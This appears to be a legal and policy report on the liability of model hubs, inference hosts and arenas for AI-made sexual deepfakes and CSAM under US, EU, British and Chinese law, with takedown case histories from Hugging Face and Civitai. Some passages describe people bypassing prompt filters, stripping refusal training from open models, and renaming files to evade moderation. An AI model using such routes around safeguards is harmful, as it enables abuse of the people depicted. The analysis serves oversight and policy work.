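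Three Tennessee teenagers brought a class action against xAI in March 2026, alleging that people had used Grok to turn real photographs of the plaintiffs into child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They also object to xAI licensing the technology to other companies' apps, according to their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026). For inference hosts, the licensing is the most important part of the case, because they too sell access to apps and may know little about what an app's users ask for.

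In July the plaintiffs added Stability AI, the developer of the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion. WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* reports that the plaintiffs allege the app on one perpetrator's phone relied on Stability's models. They also allege that Stability removed sexual content from version 2's training data, lost users, and then chose to drop the restriction from later versions. Lieff Cabraser also alleges that the models were trained partly on child sexual abuse material.

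If a court accepts that Stability's release of its model weights was defective design, lawyers will presumably consider claims against the sites that distribute them next. Those sites could still invoke Section 230, which applies much more clearly to files uploaded by others than to Stability's own model.

### Child sexual abuse material

Section 230 gives no protection from federal criminal law. It is a federal crime to knowingly distribute or possess CSAM, which is defined to include pictures altered to show an identifiable child and stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". A prosecutor might argue that this definition covers a model that had memorised an illegal photograph and could reproduce it, an argument close to Gorwa and Veale's comparison of models to compressed files. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the hub acted knowingly, and no one appears to have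 tried this yet.

A separate law requires online providers to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house, once they have actual knowledge of it. Providers include services that offer computer storage or processing to the public, so the law probably covers hubs, inference hosts and arenas. A provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer than 100 million monthly users. The law does not require providers to search for CSAM, so a host that keeps few records of requests, as DeepInfra does, will have less to report than one that inspects everything.

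The duty also allows reports that are useless to investigators. One plaintiff in the xAI case says that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a photograph taken when she was about 11. By her account, the company sent NCMEC a single tip, without any of the images, and did not give investigators his internet address despite repeated requests. NCMEC wrote in March 2026 that many companies' reports lack enough information to act on because the law does not require them to include it.

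### The 48-hour rule

The main federal statute on sexual images of adults is the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The Act makes publishing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) a crime in many circumstances, and expressly covers AI-made images. Since 19 May 2026, a "covered platform" must also remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal duties.

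The term covers public websites and apps that either mainly provide a forum for user-generated content or regularly publish or host NCII. It excludes services that consist mainly of material the provider selected. *Mapping the Burden*, a study by Harlan, Jo and Crockett of how victims report such images, criticises the definition as unclear on whether it covers AI companies whose tools make NCII but which do not see themselves as hosts of users' content.

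Civitai clearly fits the definition, and Hugging Face probably does too, since its users supply nearly everything on it. But the removal duty applies to intimate images. If an adapter's page shows a fake nude of the actress, the hub must remove the picture within two days of a valid request. The hub can apparently leave up the adapter that made the picture, because the adapter is not itself an image, and anyone who downloads the adapter can make more.

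An inference host that sends an image privately to one customer doesn't look much like a forum. Arena is harder to classify. Its users supply the prompts but not the answers, and most conversations never appear on a public page. Arena would have a much weaker argument that it isn't a forum if it published a gallery of users' images or released a dataset that included any of those images.

Harlan and colleagues also report a concern from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline for victims, that the Act has no safeguard against false complaints. The Act also protects platforms from claims over material they remove in good faith. A platform with a small staff therefore has an incentive to remove material before checking whether the complaint is valid.

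### State laws on deepfake services

California's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), in force since January 2026, targets the companies that keep deepfake services running. It allows a person shown in sexual deepfakes to sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" their creation and disclosure. Recklessness is easier to prove than the actual knowledge that the Florida court required in *Garcia*.

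The law defines a deepfake pornography service as a site, app or other service whose "primary purpose" is to create such material. Neither Hugging Face nor Arena fits this definition. But an inference host would be supplying a deepfake service if it sold images to an undressing app, and so would a hub if the app ran as a demo on its servers.

Suppose a woman writes to the inference host on 1 March, using the contact address on its website. She names the app, describes what the host does for it, gives her contact details and encloses evidence that the app makes illegal images. If by 31 March the host has not taken every necessary step to stop supplying the app, a court will presume that it knowingly or recklessly helped. Instead of proving her actual losses, she can ask for between $1,500 and $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the host acted with malice. A public prosecutor can seek $25,000 per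 violation without proving that anyone suffered harm, or $50,000 if there was malice. The app's operator cannot use a notice telling users to obtain consent as a defense.

Minnesota's law, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, goes further. It forbids anyone who controls a website, program or other service from letting a user "access, download, or use" it to make realistic fake nudes of an identifiable person. It has no primary-purpose test, so it can apply to a general image model, and the penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

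The word "download" seems to extend the law to hubs. But the law exempts tools that require the user's own technical skill, defined as substantial use of individual skill and judgement in controlling the output. A demo where visitors upload a photograph and press a button would not qualify for the exemption. A hub could argue that a set of weights the user must install and configure does qualify, although installing software is not obviously the same as exercising skill over the picture.

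The text of both states' laws leaves Section 230 intact. If a court decides that Section 230 protects a hub's storage of an adapter, neither law can override that protection. An inference host has a weaker claim to immunity, so it faces more risk under these laws.

xAI sued Minnesota days before the ban took effect on 1 August 2026. A federal judge refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September, pointing to the company's delay in suing and the strong public interest in preventing harm, according to Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). A federal appeals court has put the law on hold, CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reported. It presumably did so after 4 September, since the attorney general's office described the ban as still in effect that day. A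 pause of this kind does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

Other states have less sweeping rules. Texas also targets operators of undressing services, while Florida and Utah require platforms to remove NCII on request, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in mid-January 2026, Biometric Update reported, but the bill still needed the House's approval. It would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes. Another bill, which a Senate committee approved in May, would stop US intelligence agencies from buying models capable of generating NCII or CSAM, according to Harlan and colleagues. It would restrict a platform's sales to those agencies without affecting what it could host for everyone else.

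### Frontier-safety laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risks from the most powerful models by regulating their developers. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

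Hubs, inference hosts and arenas do not become frontier developers by storing, running or ranking a frontier model. A company that also trains frontier models would have duties for those models, so these laws could cover Nvidia's own models, but owning Hugging Face would not extend Nvidia's duties to models that other people upload. This leaves a gap when a frontier model's weights are public. The developer must publish its safety plans, but these laws don't require the hub to check that a modified copy still has the original safeguards.

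### Are weights speech?

Hubs and developers could also argue in their defence that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. The best precedents concern source code, the human-readable text of a program. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech, but still upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The order targeted what the program did, and the court held that the government could regulate that.

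Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers can read source code to learn how someone solved a problem, but nobody can read 32 billion numbers that way. A developer could answer that researchers study weights with software and publish them to share results. A court might well accept this and treat a general ban on publishing weights as a restriction on speech. Under *Corley*, though, a narrower rule against distributing models built to undress people in images would have a decent chance of surviving.

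The *Garcia* court said it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. Goldman calls this plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech, and thinks the real difficulty is identifying the speaker. The court did let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

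In the Minnesota case, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that any speech interest belongs to xAI's users and not to the company. xAI objects that the ban's definition of an "intimate part" covers parts of the body that people routinely show in public, according to Fortune (2026). This objection could succeed even if making fake nudes is not protected speech, because courts can strike down a speech law for being far too broad. Among earlier laws on election deepfakes, California's was blocked by a court on free-speech grounds, while Minnesota's had so far survived.

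A hub could also claim that choosing which models to host is its own speech. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's material can be expressive. This would help a hub that picked its models carefully, but it would be much less help to one that hosted three million uploads without looking at them.

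## Duties under European Union and British law

A hub that leaves a model online after a victim complains takes a much bigger legal risk in the European Union than in the United States, where it can usually keep its Section 230 immunity. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, protects a company from liability for what users store with it only while the company doesn't know that the material is illegal. The AI Act regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate toys or lifts, and since 2 December 2026 it has banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Neither law has a category for model hubs.

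### Reporting a model to a hub

The DSA defines a hosting service as one that stores information that users provide, at their request. Weights are information, so a hub is a hosting service. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for illegal content if it has no actual knowledge of the content, or acts quickly to remove it once it knows. When a victim seeks damages, the host also loses this safe harbour if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. If a hub loses the safe harbour, national law determines whether it is liable.

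Article 8 prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. France could not order Hugging Face to test all three million of its models for harmful uses, although a court could order it to remove a particular model. A hub may also search for illegal content voluntarily without losing the safe harbour, but if it finds any, that knowledge obliges it to act.

Usually that knowledge comes from a complaint. Article 16 requires every host to provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content. The person reporting explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact web address, and states that she is reporting in good faith. She also gives her name and email address, except when reporting CSAM. The hub must then decide carefully and without undue delay, and tell her the result.

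A report gives a host knowledge of illegal content only if a careful host could see the illegality without detailed legal analysis. A report of an adapter whose page advertises nudes of a named actress should meet that test. A report that a general image model could produce such pictures probably wouldn't, because the host would have to test the model and work out what the law requires.

The DSA sets no fixed deadline for removal, and Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) count this among the law's failures in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait or biography.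 Removal rules do little against those pages because no image exists until a visitor uses the tool to make one.

A hub that shows its files to the public is also an "online platform" under the DSA. It must therefore let users challenge moderation decisions, cooperate with independent dispute bodies, give priority to reports from approved "trusted flaggers", and suspend people who frequently upload plainly illegal material. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are exempt from most of these duties. Platforms must also protect minors, but the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise against age checks that reveal exactly who a user is.

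Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks that their whole service creates. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide. The DSA also counts visitors without accounts, but Hugging Face is probably still well below the threshold. For most hubs, then, the DSA works mainly through complaints, which victims can make only after they find the model.

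### Is generating an answer a form of hosting?

An inference host fits the definition less easily. A customer who asks for a picture provides the request but not the picture, and under the DSA's preamble the safe harbour does not cover information that comes from the service provider itself. The neutrality argument that an American host might make under Section 230 seems weak here too, because the definition depends on who provided the information.

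The same company may still be a hosting service for other parts of its business. If a customer uploads a private model and rents a server to run it, the company is storing the customer's weights at the customer's request. The preamble lists cloud computing among hosting services. Saved prompts and chat histories could also count as stored information, although this wouldn't necessarily protect the company if a newly generated answer caused the harm.

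Arena stores its users' prompts and the answers that other companies' models produce at Arena's request. It could argue that the developers supply those answers as users of its service, but this is strained when Arena itself chose and ran a developer's open-weight model. Most conversations are also not published on its site, so Arena could be a host for some material without being an online platform.

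The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the nudification ban, recognises that an AI system can itself qualify as a very large online platform or search engine. AI services can therefore fall under the DSA, but the regulation doesn't settle whether an ordinary inference host does.

An inference host outside the DSA's hosting category would not have to run a notice procedure, but it would also lose the safe harbour and have to defend itself under ordinary national law from the start.

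### Who is the provider of an AI system?

The AI Act assigns duties according to a company's role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A distributor is someone else in the supply chain who makes the system available in the EU. Cooley, a law firm, also lists importers, who bring foreign companies' systems into the EU.

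The Act also distinguishes a model from a system. The weights of FLUX.2 dev are a model. If someone builds a web page where visitors can type requests to the model, the page and the model together form a system. Many of the Act's rules, including the nudification ban, apply to systems.

A hub that only stores weights is therefore a distributor at most, and the Act's specific duties for distributors concern high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, summarised by EU Reporter (2025), cover models trained with more than 10^23 computing operations that can generate language, or images or video from text. Under the guidelines, a developer who uploads such a model to someone else's repository remains its provider. A person who modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification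 uses more than about a third of the original's training compute, which is far more than a hobbyist would use to make an adapter.

An inference host's role depends on what it sells. A company that buys access to a model and builds a photo-editing app is normally the app's provider. If the host puts the same model on its own branded web page, it is plausibly a provider too. A host can also inherit the developer's duties. For example, Tencent's licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0 excludes the EU. Under the guidelines, a company that nevertheless built the model into a system and sold that system in the EU could count as the model's provider.

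Arena builds its own page, chooses the models and puts its name on the service, so a regulator could call it the provider of a system made from other companies' models. Arena could answer that it only lets visitors use systems that others provide. This matters because providers of generative systems must mark their output as artificial. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, and providers that fail to label output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

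The Act exempts systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, subject to the transparency rules or prohibited. Alexandersson (2026) points out the last of these exceptions in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*. The Act also excuses developers of open general-purpose models from some paperwork, provided that the model doesn't pose what the Act calls systemic risk. FLUX.2 dev shouldn't qualify for either exemption because its licence forbids commercial use.

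### The ban on nudification systems

The Commission at first doubted that a new ban was needed. Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, told members of the European Parliament that existing laws, starting with the DSA, were enough to ensure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Early in 2026, people used Grok to make many sexualised deepfakes, some of children, and legislators continued to pursue the ban.

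Parliament approved the ban on 16 June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Stanciuc reports that the vote was 423 to 57. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the ban on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The ban was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that mostly simplified or delayed other AI rules. The package entered into force on 27 July, and companies had until 2 December to comply with the ban.

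The final text prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel provision covers systems that produce CSAM, even if the child depicted is not a real person. INHOPE, a network of hotlines that receive reports of such material, stresses in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that the law does not ban all image generators.

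A provider breaks the rule if making such material is the system's intended purpose, as with an app that advertises undressing. A general image generator can break it too, if three things are true:

- its design or capabilities make the prohibited output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
- users can get that output without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or heard about.

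The preamble gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and accepting reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A single user bypassing a filter once would not automatically make a system illegal, but a provider that knew about an easy bypass and ignored it would face much greater legal risk. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, cites the prompt blocking used by OpenAI and Google as an example of existing safeguards and notes that people can get around it.

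What counts as reasonable also depends on how the developer releases the system. The developer of an open-weight model can clean its data and train it to refuse, but cannot run a filter on somebody else's computer. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, had warned against making open-source developers liable for every misuse by other people. Köver thinks the law takes account of this concern, because someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards becomes responsible for the result.

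That reading works well when removing the safeguards takes real effort. But the law does not define a "significant technical modification". Training a model for several days probably qualifies. Loading a ready-made adapter, which may take a few clicks, is harder to classify. If it isn't significant, developers of many open image models could be responsible for what their models do with strangers' adapters. If it is, a developer could publish a model knowing how easily people will convert it and still comply.

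The AI Act prohibits the use of these systems by a "deployer", a term that excludes personal, non-professional activity. The ban is therefore narrower than Stanciuc and Alexandersson suggest, since both describe it as applying to private individuals. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague for his own amusement could argue that the Act doesn't apply to him, although he may have committed a crime under national law. A regulator might reply that abusing another person is not purely personal.

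Testers also need to be careful. The CSAM provision allows testing where national law recognises it as a defence. The provision on adults has no similar clause, but it applies only when the depicted person hasn't consented, so an auditor can avoid most of the difficulty by using photographs of volunteers.

#### Whether the ban reaches hubs

The regulation addresses providers and deployers and does not mention hubs. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system for the first time, which the uploader does and the hub normally doesn't. Alexandersson also considers it unclear whether sharing only the weights, rather than a finished system, is covered. Shultz and colleagues had urged the EU to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models.

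The ban still affects hubs through the DSA, whose definition of illegal content includes information that is unlawful because of a related activity. If a demo is a prohibited system, a victim can report the demo as well as the pictures it made. A hub that understands the report and leaves the demo running risks losing its safe harbour. The American 48-hour rule, by contrast, apparently lets a hub delete a fake nude and keep the tool. EU product-safety law also allows authorities to order online services to remove or block a dangerous product when less severe measures fail.

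National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Germany has assigned enforcement to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which has received more than 40 new posts for AI work, according to a report Köver cites. The AI Office handles systems built into the largest platforms and systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority would normally handle a hobbyist's demo.

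On the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent questions under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how nudification apps reach people through their services. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced no proceedings under the ban itself. None of the four is a model hub, although Stan (2026) had reported in July, in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, that an audit found popular tools on Hugging Face that would undress a woman on request. Companies must already comply with the ban, but the guidelines explaining its test are still in draft, and the Commission is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027.

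A separate change to EU criminal law may go further on CSAM. INHOPE reports that in June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on rules that address AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce it. The rules still needed formal adoption, after which each member state would have to write them into its own law.

### A stranger's demo on a hub

Suppose a man in Lyon downloads an open-weight image model, trains it to stop refusing requests, and puts it on a hub as a free demo, which runs on processors the hub lends him. Visitors upload a photograph, type what they want changed, and receive a new picture. A student in Ghent then learns that a classmate has used the demo to make a fake nude image of her.

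The man is the most likely provider because he developed the modified system and offered it under his account name. If his page advertises undressing, that is the system's intended purpose. If he calls it a "creative photo editor", an authority would try ordinary requests, check whether the demo repeatedly produced nudes, and look for safeguards. An open-source licence wouldn't help him. He might argue that he never placed anything on the market because that requires commercial activity, but the definition of "putting into service" doesn't mention commercial activity.

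The hub did not develop the demo or offer it as its own, so it is probably not the provider, but it may be a distributor. It could also be a deployer if a court decided that running the demo on its processors counted as using the system under its own authority. Even then, the ban would apply only if the hub used the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

The student sends the hub the demo's address, explains what it does and includes evidence that it digitally undresses people without their consent. The hub should then be able to see that the demo is illegal. If it switches the demo off, it must give the man its reasons. Because the hub is an online platform, it must also give him at least six months to appeal.

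If the hub does nothing, it risks losing the safe harbour for the stored demo. The student could then ask a Belgian court for damages, but she would have to show that Belgian law makes the hub responsible. She could also argue that the safe harbour never covered the picture, because the hub's own processors generated it. No EU court appears to have decided this point.

Removing the demo leaves the man's weights on the hub and any copies on other people's computers. The hub's terms will usually allow it to delete the weights, but it is doubtful that the ban requires it to, because the weights alone are a model and not a system. The man's description of the model matters because a page that advertises undressing and includes working software comes much closer to offering a prohibited system than a file with no instructions does.

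### Product liability

The student may also have a claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. The 1985 directive it replaces left the status of software uncertain. The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether they run in the cloud or on a customer's device.

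Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of private data. The student could not claim for humiliation alone; a doctor would have to confirm a condition such as an anxiety disorder. If the demo lacked safeguards that EU law requires to protect people from this kind of injury, a court could presume that it was defective.

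But the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The man in Lyon may not be liable, since he charged nothing. A company that used his free model in a paid app would be liable, and it couldn't shift responsibility for the student's claim to him. Software supplied free of charge can still be commercial, for instance when users provide personal data in exchange. Black Forest Labs would struggle to describe FLUX.2 dev as non-commercial, since the company collects downloaders' contact details and sells licences for business use.

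Hubs have a fairly strong defence. An online platform can be liable in the same way as a distributor only if consumers can use it to make contracts with traders and it presents the product so that an average consumer would think the platform supplied it. A hub that offers free downloads from named third parties hardly fits these conditions. A platform that does meet them can usually still avoid liability by identifying a manufacturer or another responsible business in the EU within a month of the victim's request. An inference host that sells a model under its own brand is much more exposed to liability, because it may count as the manufacturer.

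The neighbour injured by a man following an Arena answer would face a different problem, because the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. She would have to argue that the software was defective because it gave such an answer, and Arena would reply that her claim concerned the information itself. The court in *Garcia* similarly distinguished an app's design from the ideas in its conversations.

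### Britain

Britain left the EU before any of these laws were adopted. Its main law on platforms is the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act covers services where users can encounter content that other users have uploaded or generated. Unlike the DSA, it requires every such service with enough of a connection to Britain to assess the risk of illegal content in advance and take proportionate steps to prevent the worst kinds.

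A model hub is a user-to-user service under the Online Safety Act 2023 because its users can see what others upload. The Act's definition of content includes "data of any description", which appears broad enough to cover model weights. But the Act defines illegal content in terms of words, images, speech or sounds, and that description fits a sample picture on a model's page much better than it fits the weights. A hub's clearest duties under the Act therefore concern material that people can see or hear.

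In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom explained how the Act applies to generative AI. The Act covers sites where users share AI images or chatbots they have made with each other, and tools that search several websites. Services that can generate pornography must check that their users are adults. A chatbot that does none of these things and talks to one person at a time falls outside the Act. Many inference hosts would therefore fall outside it, and Arena's ordinary text battles might too, but the Act might cover battles between models that search the web.

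In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, the operator of a nudification site, £50,000 under the age-check rule for failing to keep children out. The fine did not penalise the site for generating nude images of women. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025 and since passed into law, also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. A hub that found such a model among its files would need to remove it quickly, because possession is a crime as well as supply. Parts of an Act like this often take effect only on a date set by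 ministers, so prosecutors may not be able to use a new offence as soon as the Act is passed.

In January 2026 ministers said they would use the same bill to ban nudification tools, which they described as apps designed for that purpose. This would cover an app whose page said it was for nudification, but it is narrower than the EU ban, which also covers general image generators without adequate safeguards. The government separately proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can produce CSAM, because a developer that tried this without permission could commit a crime.

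British law sets stricter deadlines than EU law. According to Shultz and colleagues, new British rules require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours, as in the United States. But Britain has not adopted the EU's new product liability rules. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly treat downloaded software as a product, and the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing the Act.

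### China

China gives companies that run models much more responsibility for what those models produce. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023, treat a company that offers such a service to the public as the producer of the generated content. This includes companies that provide access through a programming interface, so an inference host can't claim to be a neutral store. A host that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model, and report to the authorities. If a customer uses the service for illegal activity, the host must warn the customer or restrict or end the service, keep records and file a report. Services that can influence public opinion also need a security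 assessment and must register their algorithms. The Measures do not apply to research that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. They contain no separate duties for a site that only stores weights, so a hub's position is less certain than an inference host's.

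## What has led hubs to remove models

Hubs began removing models before most of these laws took effect. Most removals known to outsiders followed bad publicity or pressure from a business partner. In the first well-known case, the hub wrote its rules only after removing the model.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, created GPT-4chan by fine-tuning the open text model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a gathering place for the far right. As a prank, he used it to run a chatbot on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times before he shut it off. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it or try it in the browser.

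Gorwa and Veale report that a graduate student tried the browser version four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Several prominent researchers accused Kilcher of deliberately provoking controversy.

Hugging Face had no content policy at the time. Its terms banned unlawful and misleading content and allowed it to remove anything it had "a concern" about, so staff could remove the model but had no standard for deciding whether to. They discussed what to do publicly on the model's page. Three days after the upload, Delangue wrote there that the experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate", but that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser version and one-click deployment. The staff later decided to block access completely.

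Delangue's compromise would have kept the model available to people who study toxic speech while discouraging visitors who only wanted to play with it. It wouldn't have stopped anyone able to write a simple chatbot, as Kilcher had. One anonymous user objected to the block, arguing that "a model is a tool".

That August, Hugging Face published a content policy with rules for comments and discussions. Models and datasets were subject only to public discussion, and the policy gave no criteria for deciding the outcome. In June 2023 the company replaced this policy with one list of restricted content for everything on the site. It also said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. GPT-4chan would probably break the new ban on content that promotes hate speech, though Kilcher could still argue that he built it for research.

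### A singing president

The new list also banned anything that violated an applicable licence. In August 2023 Hugging Face received a request to take down a model that appears to have generated recordings of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. The model relied on a voice-conversion program whose licence prohibited "religious and political activities", and Hugging Face removed the model for breaking that clause. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder of the company also said that impersonating someone without consent broke Hugging Face's terms. The site still hosted similar models of Joe Biden.

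Hugging Face at first blacked out part of the request to remove the model. After news coverage, it revealed more and said that the rightsholder had sent the request, but Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether the Chinese government had applied any pressure. Hugging Face also removed a model named after Winnie the Pooh, a common joke about Xi, without publishing any request. GitHub, a code-sharing site, received a very similar demand from the Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently left many of the targeted projects online for users in other countries.

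Licence enforcement isn't always a neutral way to moderate, even though the hub only applies terms that somebody else wrote, because developers can write almost anything into a licence. If a programmer who dislikes politics prohibits political uses of a model, and the hub enforces every clause mainly when someone complains, it can end up banning satire of whichever leader has the most determined supporters.

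### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. When users asked about its legal responsibilities, staff replied that they had copied their terms from a standard hosting contract and that none of them were lawyers. In mid-2023 the company wrote proper rules, which allowed models of real people but banned sexual or suggestive pictures of them.

On Civitai, Amazon software flagged images that might be sexual, and a human moderator reviewed new images from any model marked as depicting a real person. Uploaders marked their own models, so they could avoid the review by leaving the mark off. Gorwa and Veale noted that the site hosted celebrity models alongside pornographic ones, and that users could easily combine the two. Some users responded to the new rules by downloading every celebrity model they liked in case Civitai deleted it.

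The site kept its celebrity models until May 2025, when it banned all models of real people under pressure from the companies that process card payments. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had copied data from the site, found that it deleted at least 50,000 of these models.

A payment processor doesn't have to prove that a model is illegal, or even harmful, before it drops a customer. This makes it much more powerful than a victim with a complaint, but also less selective. The great majority of the deleted models depicted female celebrities, but two depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might well have wanted those to mock him.

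Users began organising an archive when Civitai first hinted at new rules, and the company later gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that volunteers had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face by July. They gave the files bland names that did not mention the person depicted, and a separate website listed which file was which.

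Moderators who judge a model by its title and description would have seen nothing wrong. Hugging Face's consent rule covered sexual content, not all models of real people. The company did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment.

On these figures, about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face. The true share could be higher, because 404 Media could count only the copies it traced. Even so, Civitai's ban probably made most of the models harder to find, since people could no longer browse a gallery for them and had to know about the archive.

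Hugging Face could also have caught many of the copies with little effort. Civitai identifies every model by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so an exact copy has the same hash even if it is renamed. Civitai could have shared its list of deleted models, and Hugging Face could have checked uploads against it. Uploaders would eventually have learned to alter the files slightly, which changes the hash. Hugging Face would also have had to decide whether to delete the Putin models.

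### What Hugging Face did with journalists' links

More than a week after 404 Media's report, the models were still online. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, described some that did state their purpose. One was for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in the sample pictures, and it had been on Hugging Face for almost five months. Dozens of others had explicit file names. These models broke the existing consent rule, so Hugging Face didn't need a new policy to remove them.

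Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links shortly before publication. By 24 July 2025 the company had removed some but not all of the models. A video model of the same actress was still available, and its description referred to a film released when she was 15. Hugging Face had not banned the accounts that had uploaded most of the material, and those accounts held many similar models that were not on the list. Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, said that its team was always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report such models on the site or by email. She did not answer when asked whether the company searched for such models itself.

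Removing only the listed files was a weak response. When one account has uploaded dozens of adapters for making fake nudes, a moderator who receives a link to one can see the rest in the same folder.

Eleven months later, in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. The people targeted included sitting members of Congress from both parties and one of the country's top judges. Transformer sent Hugging Face the links again, and the company had not commented by publication. Most of the uploaders from 2025 still had accounts, but some or all of their material was gone, including the sexual image model of the actress.

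*Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an AI Forensics audit published a month later, reported similar problems in the demos that Hugging Face runs on its own servers.

### The dispute over uncensored models

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 language models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is about 0.2% of the models on the site, though uploaders don't have to use the tags.

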